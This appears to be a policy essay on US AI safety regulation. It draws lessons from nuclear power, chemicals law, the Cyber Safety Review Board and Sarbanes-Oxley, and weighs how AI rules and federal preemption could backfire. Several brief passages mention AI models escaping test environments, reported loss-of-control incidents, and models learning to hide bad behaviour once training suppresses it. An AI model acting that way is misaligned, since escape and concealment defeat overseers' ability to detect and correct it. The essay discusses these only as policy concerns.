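Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission tightened its rules sharply after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in an accident that killed nobody.

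American reactors became much more expensive to build after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that most of those finished after the accident cost $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Reactors finished before it had rarely cost more than about $2,500. Construction times roughly doubled, to more than ten years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no permit to build a new power reactor from 1979 to 2011.

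Regulation caused some of the rise in US nuclear construction costs and some of the cancellations, but it is unclear how much. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervising workers, made up over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation probably raised these costs, since builders had to redesign plants halfway through when the rules changed. The paper also found that the cost of the reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Utilities were already canceling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. In South Korea, where companies built the same designs repeatedly, costs fell.

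Utilities often burned coal instead. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity generation and health* (2007) that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces almost 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause about 190 deaths a year at that rate. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide since 1971.

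Nobody knows how many reactors utilities would have built under better rules, so these figures do not show how many people American regulators killed. In one case, however, the link between regulation and harm is fairly direct. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large nuclear plants in 1985, after the Three Mile Island accident had made inspectors stricter. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal replaced nearly all the lost power and that babies born in the most affected places weighed about 5 per cent less.

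The industry had also missed a warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake but corrected it in time. The operators at Three Mile Island never heard about it. After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share such lessons. American reactors have since had no comparable accident, and they now run about 90 per cent of the time, up from less than 60 per cent in 1980. So better safety practice didn't always reduce output.

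### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict or ban dangerous chemicals, but the agency had to show that a chemical might be risky before it could make a company test it. Showing that often required the data that the tests would have produced. By 2005, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce.

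The EPA's biggest attempt to use the law was a ban on asbestos, which causes cancer. It started work in 1979 and issued the ban in 1989, but two years later a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck most of it down. The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would deal with the danger. *Three Years After* (McLean, 2020) explains that the court faulted the EPA for comparing a ban only with no further regulation, and not with milder measures such as warning labels. The judges also objected that some substitutes caused cancer, and that parts of the ban would cost $30 million to $40 million for each life saved.

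Some of those criticisms were reasonable, but the ruling made the agency give up. It finished no other rule against an existing chemical under that part of the act until 2019. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* counts only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, including asbestos, that the EPA had tried to restrict under it. According to Rothschild (2024), lawyers came to regard the act as a "dead letter".

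Congress reformed the act in June 2016, by 403 votes to 12 in the House and a voice vote in the Senate. The EPA now judges whether a chemical is too risky without considering costs, and it no longer has to meet the "least burdensome" test. The agency must keep at least 20 chemicals under evaluation at any time, and new chemicals need its approval before companies can sell them. State laws helped bring about this deal, as they may for AI. Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) write in *What the "New TSCA" Has Accomplished* that reform gained momentum when states began passing their own chemical laws. The industry supported the bill, which generally stops states from setting different rules for a chemical once the EPA has acted.

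Since the repair, the EPA has finished rules on ten existing chemicals. In 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to that ban. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. The EPA was partly lucky, because the court ruled only that the challengers had failed to prove their right to sue. Two months earlier the same court had thrown out the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. The judges found the agency's risk assessment arbitrary and insufficiently supported by evidence, according to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026).

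### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The new board started work the next year. Its members were government officials and private experts. It had no basis in statute and could not subpoena evidence.

Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, called its security culture inadequate and noted that the company still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft accepted the findings and tied part of its executives' pay to security. A board without legal power can therefore bring about changes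 when the company cooperates and the report embarrasses it.

On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. In a memo, the department gave its reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine American telecommunications firms, and never finished. Nobody had revived the board by July 2026.

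The National Transportation Safety Board has kept investigating crashes since 1967 because Congress set its duties in law and funds it. The president can still fire board members, as Trump did with one in May 2025, but can't close the agency by memo.

### Learning from small failures

Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from mistakes that hurt few people or none. Frontier AI has had many such mistakes, including dozens of cases of lost control that OpenAI reported to California's investigators but not to the public. Competitors might have learned from these cases, as they might have from the United crew's near miss in 1974, but no law required OpenAI to share them.

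Pilots report their own mistakes because they get some protection in return. The FRONTIER Act offers employees of AI companies much less protection. Rivals could also learn an AI company's trade secrets from a detailed report, which is a smaller problem for airlines because most of them fly the same few types of plane.

Safety lessons about AI may also go out of date sooner than those about aircraft. An airliner flies for 25 years or more, so a fault that one crew discovers may matter to thousands of later flights. Companies replace AI models within months. A lesson about isolating a test network should still apply to the next model, but a lesson about what made one model misbehave may not. If a developer trains a model until the bad behavior is no longer visible, the model may have learned to hide it, a problem that aircraft inspectors don't face.

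The biggest difference between aviation and AI is how bad the worst failures could be. A plane crash almost never kills more than a few hundred people, and investigators can study the wreckage while other planes keep flying. A severe loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to apply the lessons.

### Measuring whether the rules work

The FAA can count deaths, and the FDA can require a trial comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not. These results are sometimes wrong, but regulators can use them to defend a decision and to notice when a rule has failed. The EPA had much weaker evidence about most chemicals, which is one reason its rules have done badly in court.

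Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk from AI in this way. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would offer limited reassurance, because even if the risk were 26 per cent every year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of such a run. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Nuclear regulators also have few accidents to learn from, because meltdowns are rare. Their engineers instead estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, which they can observe. AI researchers can't do this yet, because they don't know which parts of a model would have to fail or how often those parts do. A regulator could count how often models escape from test environments, but companies would find more escapes if they looked harder, so the count might rise even as safety improved.

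Cyberattacks by AI are easier to measure than loss of control. Officials can test whether a model breaks into a realistic network and whether a new safeguard stops it. Regulation of AI hacking could therefore come to resemble aviation regulation sooner.

### Powers that last and can be used

American AI safety partly meets the last condition. The state laws are statutes, so they will outlast the governors who signed them. CAISI could still be disbanded, as the Cyber Safety Review Board was, whereas the FRONTIER Act's office would be permanent.

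The chemicals law shows that a law can last without being effective. It stayed on the books for 40 years, but the EPA could hardly use it because the agency had to prove both that a chemical was dangerous and that no milder rule would be enough. Anthropic's draft federal bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, so it might never stop a model that officials had good reason to fear.

Congress could amend such a law, but it took 25 years to do so after the asbestos ruling. Even the successes were slow by the standards of AI. The risk of dying on a flight has fallen by about 7 per cent a year, according to MIT's *Study*. If a hypothetical 2 per cent yearly risk of AI catastrophe fell at that rate, the cumulative risk over ten years would be about 14 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the yearly risk stayed constant.

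## How could AI safety rules do harm?

The 1976 chemicals law left people exposed to old dangers, but it didn't create new ones. Some critics argue that AI rules could do worse by making a catastrophe more likely. Tabarrok's essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* makes a version of this argument. A 2023 post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, illustrates it with four short stories that aren't meant as predictions. The economist John Cochrane, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, argues more generally that governments shouldn't regulate a new technology until they have seen what goes wrong.

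Tabarrok expects governments to neglect the risk of extinction because most of the victims would live in other countries and most of the damage would come after the next election. He says governments have treated public debt and climate change the same way. A commenter called cousin_it replied that companies would make even stranger guardians because they care mainly about the next quarter's profit. The commenter added that if politicians followed only their own interests, they would all obey the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. Since governments and companies both have bad incentives, the argument has to depend on the specific ways rules could backfire.

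### Misdirected effort and paper compliance

In one of the stories, a safety researcher called Alice suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests missed, but the regulator is holding up the release because the model is bad at recognizing people with facial tattoos or piercings. Alice's manager tells her to work only on the recognition problem or lose her job.

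The same thing could happen in any regulated company. Lawmakers can list only the dangers they know about. Failing an item on the list delays the product, so managers assign their safety staff to the listed items.

The post compares this to the ethics boards that review medical research. In the 2000s Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, used a simple checklist to cut catheter infections in Michigan's intensive-care units by about two thirds. In 2007 a federal office objected that the project had not gone through full ethics review, and the researchers stopped collecting data until the office relented early the next year.

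Politicians can also misdirect a safety campaign before any law passes. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI head Sam Altman's warning about human survival and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Tabarrok took this as a sign that senators would use fear of AI for their own causes. Blumenthal has since co-written a bill on testing advanced models, which suggests that he now takes the safety concern more seriously.

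A commenter on a similar post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, expected AI rules to be the usual mix of useless, harmful and helpful, but thought a single good rule could be worth more than all the rest. That may be true, but the good rule wouldn't help Alice.

California avoided Alice's problem by letting companies decide what to test, but this also lets a company satisfy the law with a vague document, as xAI does. Bullock still approves of California's light regulation, but wants the Commerce Department to be able to set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the department 180 days to write such minimum requirements and make it review them every year. If the department kept to that schedule, its requirements would at least be newer than the list in Alice's story.

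### False assurance

Official approval can make people less careful. Customers stop asking questions, and an employee with doubts has to argue against a certificate.

For example, before the financial crisis of 2008, American regulators let banks and insurers rely on credit ratings even though the companies selling the bonds paid for those ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the crisis.

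The FRONTIER Act could mislead people in a similar way. Licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore accept a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that killed a million people if the model seemed likely to save more lives through medical research. Most people who read that a model's risk was "acceptable" would assume the risk was very low.

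Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, and not even for that if the verifier had followed the rules. The government would be a stronger check, because it would have to revoke the license of a verifier whose approved models turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That exception would give verifiers a good reason to report the problems they find.

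False assurance from safety rules does the most harm when people would otherwise have been cautious. But companies already sell frontier models that no government has approved, and the public uses them freely, so the rules may not make people much less cautious.

### Capture and barriers to entry

Economists have long found that established industries often use regulation to keep competitors out. Cochrane's essay, which chandsooran quotes at length in *Cochrane's Law*, relies on this finding. On a Cato Institute podcast in 2026, Cochrane applied it to AI. He said that a company that has spent $100 billion on a model that will be out of date within months doesn't want anyone building on its idea.

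A company in that position can afford to help write the rules. If the rules require a large compliance department, the company can spread the cost over billions in revenue, while a small rival may have to give up. In another of the 2023 stories, a law requires a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Useful open-source AI disappears, and the three biggest AI companies end up making more than half of everything manufactured in the United States.

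The last step is far-fetched, but privacy law has caused milder versions of the earlier ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimates that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of apps off Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo was more worried about capture than his reply to Tabarrok might suggest. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, he recalled calling it the most likely outcome. He feared a "selective pause" that would spare the big companies that most needed to stop, and said disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He thought a simple pause would be harder to corrupt than a complicated testing scheme, but he didn't expect a simple pause to happen.

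A commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* replied that even rules captured by industry would reduce the number of companies building advanced AI. Another objected that leaving advanced AI to a few companies would almost certainly end badly. Both may be right, since having fewer competitors could reduce the pressure to race but also give the remaining companies more power.

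So far, capture in American AI policy has taken a different form. The heaviest duties apply only to very large companies, and those companies have worked to weaken the rules. Lobbying softened California's law, and a few executives got Trump to shelve the first draft of his June order. Licensing would create a much bigger barrier to entry, because a new company would need permission before selling anything.

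### Careful developers and careless ones

Safety rules can also give an advantage to companies that evade them. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as small updates to avoid another round of certification, and compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX. An honest competitor would lose customers while it waited for approval.

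The FRONTIER Act partly deals with relabeling. An emergency order against a model would also cover modified versions of it and later models trained largely on its outputs. The Commerce Department would have to define which changes to a model were big enough to require a new ordinary safety report.

The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI showed a related problem, which is that companies can avoid breaking promises by not making specific ones. A limit on one measure can also push companies towards riskier methods, as Kaplan warned limits on pretraining loss could do.

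However, careful companies are also at a disadvantage without rules, because only they pay for precautions. If inspectors can tell which companies are complying, a rule costs careless companies more because they have more to change.

Slowing every developer equally would also do harm. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Tabarrok's post, noted that about 0.7 per cent of people die each year. For people alive today, he argued, a one-year pause would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted this as a fair test for people who care mainly about those now living. He thought a pause around the time AI matched human abilities would easily pass it, because the pause might improve the odds of a good outcome by ten percentage points or more. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much more than 10 per cent, was sceptical.

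The 0.7 per cent figure is close to the highest possible estimate of the harm from a year's delay in AI, because it is based on the assumption that the delay would lead to as many deaths as occur from all causes in a year. A reporting law that delayed a release by a few days would do far less harm.

### Moving development abroad

In the most dramatic of the 2023 stories, a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into closing its AI companies. Researchers move to India and Australia, and China keeps developing AI. Within four years AI is as advanced as before, but in countries that care less about safety. The safety research that Americans did on weak models in the meantime turns out to be useless.

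Cochrane also doubts that America can slow down AI in China. In 2001 President George W. Bush withheld federal money from research on new embryonic stem cell lines, but privately funded work stayed legal. Cochrane wrongly calls this a ban and cites it as a warning about excessive fear. Even without a ban, Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick found in 2006, the American share of papers on these cells had fallen.

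This argument depends heavily on how strict the rule is. No company would move thousands of engineers and several data centers abroad to avoid publishing a safety framework, and a company that did move would still have to follow the rules of any market where it sold its models. If the United States alone halted AI development, foreign companies could well catch up, which is why the MIRI researchers who want a halt drafted an international treaty.

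### Rules that outlive their purpose

Tabarrok thinks that AI safety campaigners could at best hope to match the environmental movement of the 1970s, and he considers that movement's success a warning. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok complains that the law now delays solar and wind farms, while oil and gas companies have used their political influence to get some of their projects exempted.

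An AI law could age in the same way. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, for example, could only go up. Auditors and lawyers who made a living from the old rules would have reason to defend them, and any repeal would need 60 votes in the Senate.

But Tabarrok chose one of the environmental movement's least successful laws. The same movement produced the Clean Air Act of 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the act and its later amendments prevented about 205,000 early deaths in 1990 alone. Congress can also fix a bad procedure, though it didn't set firm deadlines for environmental reviews until 2023.

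A law with an expiry date avoids this problem, but a useful law can then lapse because Congress is busy or divided. For AI, it may be safer to put an expiry date only on the parts that stop other governments from acting.

### Government power over AI

Governments may use safety powers for purposes other than safety. Tabarrok points out that they regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while racing to build nuclear weapons, and he expects them to treat AI the same way. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk gives his view some support, because it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

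The commenter quetzal_rainbow answered that governments can build dangerous AI whether or not they regulate companies, and that stopping them would take a law that binds governments too. On that view, the problem is the bill's exemption for governments, and dropping the rest of the bill would not help.

Cochrane is more worried about censorship. He told the Cato Institute that officials approving a chatbot would start by asking it who won the 2020 election. China already has a system like this. Its 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies generally have to pass a government assessment before releasing one. American officials have less power over speech because of the First Amendment, but in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

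In the same comments, Richard Ngo feared that very strong AI rules could lead to tyranny. Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under totalitarianism, replied that advanced AI itself makes tyranny more likely, and supported a pause partly to allow time to prevent it. Kokotajlo agreed that some rules would reduce the danger. For example, if companies had to tell the public what their internal systems could do, nobody could easily run a secret project.

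The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has some protections against abuse. The commerce secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order. The act would also make this power the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not use export controls for that purpose again, as Trump did against Fable 5.

But until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only to decide whether the law itself was constitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order expire after 45 days, the company might never get to challenge it in court. Six weeks is a long time in this industry, so an administration could seriously hurt a company it disliked.

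### Haste after a disaster

Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for the Boeing 737 "without killing air travel in the process". In his essay's conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he argues that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, regulators can't plan for them either. He trusts competition, the courts, the press and universities to find and fix problems as they appear.

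A regulator in 1910 could not have written those rules, but it could have started collecting crash reports. Cochrane also overlooks that if Congress does nothing until people die, it will probably write the law in a panic.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is the classic case. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, but reform had stalled when the telephone company WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting the following June. The act then passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it five weeks after WorldCom's admission. It created a board to oversee auditors, limited the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited, and required checks on companies' internal financial controls.

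Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, attacked the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She argued that Congress had adopted ideas that reformers had been promoting for years and had ignored the evidence against them. Most studies, for example, had found no evidence that auditors did worse audits when they also sold consulting. Romano wanted the rules on how companies run themselves to be optional.

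The control checks also cost more than expected. The Securities and Exchange Commission had estimated about $91,000 a year for the average company, before auditors' fees. In a 2005 survey, large companies reported an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million, including those fees.

In *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance: How Wise Is the Received Wisdom?* (2007), Robert Prentice and David Spence replied that Romano had read the research selectively and that Congress had not really rushed, because people had debated these reforms for so long. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers. Companies' financial reports seemed to have improved and the act's costs had fallen, but the research could not show that the act had caused the improvement or was worth the money.

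Costs fell partly because the law's new board could change its own standards. It replaced the most expensive one in 2007, and in 2010 Congress exempted small companies from having an auditor check their controls. An AI law written in a hurry should give an agency similar freedom to correct it.

Romano and her critics agree that the ideas in the act were already in circulation. After an AI disaster, Congress would probably also use an existing draft, so improving the current bills may be useful even if none of them passes soon.

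### Preemption

Federal preemption of state laws could do more harm than any of the duties in these bills. If Congress replaced strong state laws with a weak federal one, people would be less safe than if it had done nothing.

There is still a good case for one national rule. A company sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state sets the standard for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. The three state frontier laws already differ on deadlines and audits. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent such a patchwork. The Supreme Court is unlikely to prevent one, since in 2023 it upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise almost all of the pigs. Bullock adds that a federal agency has far more staff and experience than any state for writing detailed technical rules.

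In December 2025 President Trump tried to act without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt those laws since then. If EPIC is right, companies that want one national rule need Congress to pass a statute.

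#### Why Bullock opposed the June draft

Bullock considered the Great American AI Act the best published federal plan for frontier AI. He still judged it "net-negative" as written, because it would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model.

Some commentators thought this covered only the three frontier safety laws. Bullock expected courts to go further and look at what a law does in practice. In 2012 the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court held that the sales ban did so in effect. In the same way, judges might reject any state law that a company could obey only by changing how it trained its models.

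That could have included a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child abuse images and perhaps several states' rules on chatbots for children. Trahan's office confirmed that it included a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner. The draft therefore drew opposition from people who did not object to its safety rules.

Bullock was mainly concerned about laws that states had not written yet. He expected AI to become more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, and states to respond faster than Congress. The draft would have stopped states from responding, and might have left the country with a 2026 law that was no longer good enough. The three-year limit made this less serious, but those could be the years that matter most.

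Something like this has happened with mortgages. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. A 2012 study by Lei Ding and colleagues found that, in states with strong laws, defaults then rose on some types of loans from the exempted banks. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the housing crash.

Bullock would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI similarly said, in a story carried by ArcaMax, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

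#### The July bill and the November revision

The FRONTIER Act came close to Bullock's trade. It preempted state rules only on those three subjects, and only where the rules dealt with catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people used AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the preemption clause was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

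But the bill would have blocked more than it replaced. Its duties applied only to companies with models above 10^26 operations, while its ban on state rules protected the developer of any AI model. A state could not have required incident reports from a company whose models were all below that threshold. The ban also covered state rules on reporting failed safeguards, even though the federal list of incidents left such failures out. Unlike the ban in the June draft, this one had no expiry date.

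A lawsuit could have made these gaps much worse, because a court might have struck down the federal publication duty on free-speech grounds but kept the ban on state rules. In 2010, the Supreme Court similarly struck down the Sarbanes–Oxley Act's job protections for members of the audit board but left the rest of the act in force, although it had no severability clause.

The First Amendment binds states too, so California's publication duty might be struck down for the same reason. The bigger loss would be that states could not try alternatives, such as confidential reports or stricter audits. They could still use general laws, as California has in its suit against OpenAI, but mostly after an incident.

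Trahan's November revision would fix most of this by leaving stronger state laws in place, so states could cover smaller models and failed safeguards. That would answer Bullock's main objection, but companies would not get the single rule that Obernolte and Cruz want. Congress could give them one for a few years by preempting state law only where it imposes duties of its own, and by ending the preemption if a court strikes those duties down.

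### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks these harms by the evidence that they really happen, starting with the strongest.

| Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Capture that weakens rules | Observed in AI policy: California's law and the June order |
| Paper compliance | Observed in AI policy: xAI's framework |
| Government power used for other ends | Observed in AI policy: China's chatbot rules |
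| Outdated rules | Observed in AI policy: the 10^26 threshold. Trouble repealing them observed elsewhere: environmental reviews |
| False assurance | Observed elsewhere: credit ratings and the 737 MAX |
| Preemption of better state laws | Observed elsewhere: mortgages |
| Barriers to entry | Observed elsewhere: European privacy law |
| Misdirected effort | Observed elsewhere: the hospital checklist |
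| Haste after a disaster | Disputed elsewhere: Sarbanes–Oxley |
| Slowing careful developers most | Mostly argued, with a hint in the OpenAI dispute |
| Moving development abroad | Mostly argued, with weak support from stem cells |

Regulatory capture and paper compliance usually leave a rule too weak to do much good, but they rarely make AI more dangerous unless the weak rule replaces a better one or leads people to believe the problem is solved. There is less evidence for harms that could directly raise the risk of catastrophe, such as driving AI research to less careful countries. These harms would come mainly from strict licensing or a halt. No government has yet tried either on frontier AI, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that they would avoid these harms.

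## Are partial measures worth having?

Many supporters of AI safety bills don't expect them to be enough. Senator Josh Hawley called his own testing bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), but said that Congress needed to legislate. A modest law could reveal more about what frontier AI is doing, prepare the government for harder regulation, or give officials legal powers they may need later. A law that fails to do one of these things can still be worth passing for another.

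### Information

Most of what the federal government knows about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion column, describes the country as "flying blind" and cites a standoff between the government and Anthropic. The company denied that the technique officials had flagged was dangerous and said rival models could do the same thing, and there was no neutral way to settle the question.

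Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want two kinds of disclosure. Published documents let academics and journalists look for problems, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and details of a company's security. Companies would send the confidential reports to the federal government, because few states could store them safely or make much use of them. The reporting burden on companies could be tiny. Winter and Bullock estimate the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Companies suggested changes to that rule, but none objected to the basic idea.

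Older disclosure laws give some idea of what to expect. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies named in the first set of figures lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it was published. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, though part of the fall came from new ways of counting. Laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches had a smaller effect. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that these laws cut identity theft resulting from breaches by about 6 per cent.

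The factory law worked partly because neighbors and investors could read the figures. California keeps its AI incident reports confidential, so they will help only if officials read them and act. Companies may also fail to report. European law already requires some AI incident reports, but Herbosch writes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library. This may be partly because it is unclear what the European duty covers.

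### Capacity

Bullock's argument for preparing the federal government has five steps:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government would have to do the work, because it has far more expertise than any state and is the only body that people can realistically trust with complex national security projects.
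4. An agency can't learn to do complex regulation in days or months.
5. The federal government should therefore start learning now.

The fourth step is more convincing for writing rules than for testing models. In 2023 Britain set up the team that became its AI Security Institute, and within about a year it was publishing test results on leading models. But testing a model that a company has handed over is much easier than licensing auditors or defending a decision in court, and an agency gets little practice at either without a law to administer.

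Congress could prepare by paying for more experts, so the argument doesn't show that it has to regulate companies. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Timing is a bigger problem. If the danger is two years away and an agency needs several years to become competent, starting now is too late. The argument works best if the danger arrives in perhaps three to ten years, because an early start would then make a difference.

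*Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, made an earlier version of this argument. In it, Winter (director of the Institute for Law & AI) and Bullock wanted governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. For example, an agency would hire more specialists than its current duties required, and a reserve corps of private experts would advise the government in an emergency. They argued that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would easily justify a measure's cost.

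That reasoning works well for hiring, where the worst likely result is some wasted money, but less well for a rule that could make things worse, because the calculation must also include the chance of harm. Winter and Bullock accept this and warn governments against counterproductive measures.

In *Press Play To Continue*, published in March 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht proposed that governments start with transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and hire people who could use the information. They would then build a closely supervised market for outside assessments of AI companies, and only then write narrow rules for the problems the assessors had found. Leicht doesn't think anyone knows enough yet to choose those rules, and the plan doesn't require anyone to choose them yet. But it could take years, and Leicht admitted in March that it was already a little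 behind schedule.

AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* argues for hurrying because safety questions get harder to answer as models improve, which leaves an agency that starts late with more to learn. This is plausible, but a later agency would also have better research and AI tools.

Agencies can also lose capacity, because a statute that keeps an office open can't make a president keep good people in it. A reader of Bullock's article in AI Frontiers pointed out that the Supreme Court had just given the president control over the Federal Trade Commission, and doubted that agencies could build expert staff under that political pressure. CAISI's turnover in 2026 supports that doubt.

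### Powers for a later government

A law can give officials powers that they don't yet want to use. Bullock thinks a federal law could be worth having even if the Commerce Department ran it badly at first. If new evidence of danger made the Trump administration more willing to act, it would already have the legal powers it needed, and so would later administrations.

In 1937, a weak drug law and some trained staff saved many lives in the United States. The 1906 food and drug law didn't require anyone to test a medicine for safety. When a poisonous medicine began killing people, the Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because its maker had called it an "elixir" instead of a "solution". "Elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, and it contained none. The agency put nearly all of its 239 inspectors to work and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons.

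Congress could write better powers in advance than officials can find in an emergency. Without such powers, officials improvise, as they did with the export-control order against Fable 5. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* adds that each improvised decision sets a precedent, which can make the next one more arbitrary.

A later government may be more willing to protect people, but it may also be more willing to misuse its powers. Winter and Bullock discuss the worry that officials who have a power will look for reasons to use it. They left broader emergency powers out of their plan, partly because of the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, the administration appeared to be using powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime to punish the company over a contract negotiation. They also admit that a president might need the same powers in a real emergency.

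The authority argument is therefore riskier than the other two. A government could do a lot of damage with the power to shut down any model, but is unlikely to do much by knowing too much about AI or employing too many people who understand it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent. A proposed law has a 50 per cent chance of cutting that risk by one percentage point, a 40 per cent chance of having no effect and a 10 per cent chance of raising the risk by one point. The expected risk with the law is:

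(0.5 × 9%) + (0.4 × 10%) + (0.1 × 11%) = 9.6%

If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the law would save 4,000 lives on average, which is an excellent result for a modest law. But 96 per cent of the risk would remain. Even ten such laws, each removing 4 per cent of the remaining risk, would only lower it from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent.

The sign depends on the odds and on how large the good and bad effects are:

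| Change to the example | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| The chance of helping falls to 10%, and the chance of no effect rises to 80% | 10.0% |
| The chance of helping falls to 20%, and the chance of harm rises to 30% | 10.1% |
| The harm, if it happens, is five points instead of one | 10.0% |
| The harm, if it happens, is eight points instead of one | 10.3% |

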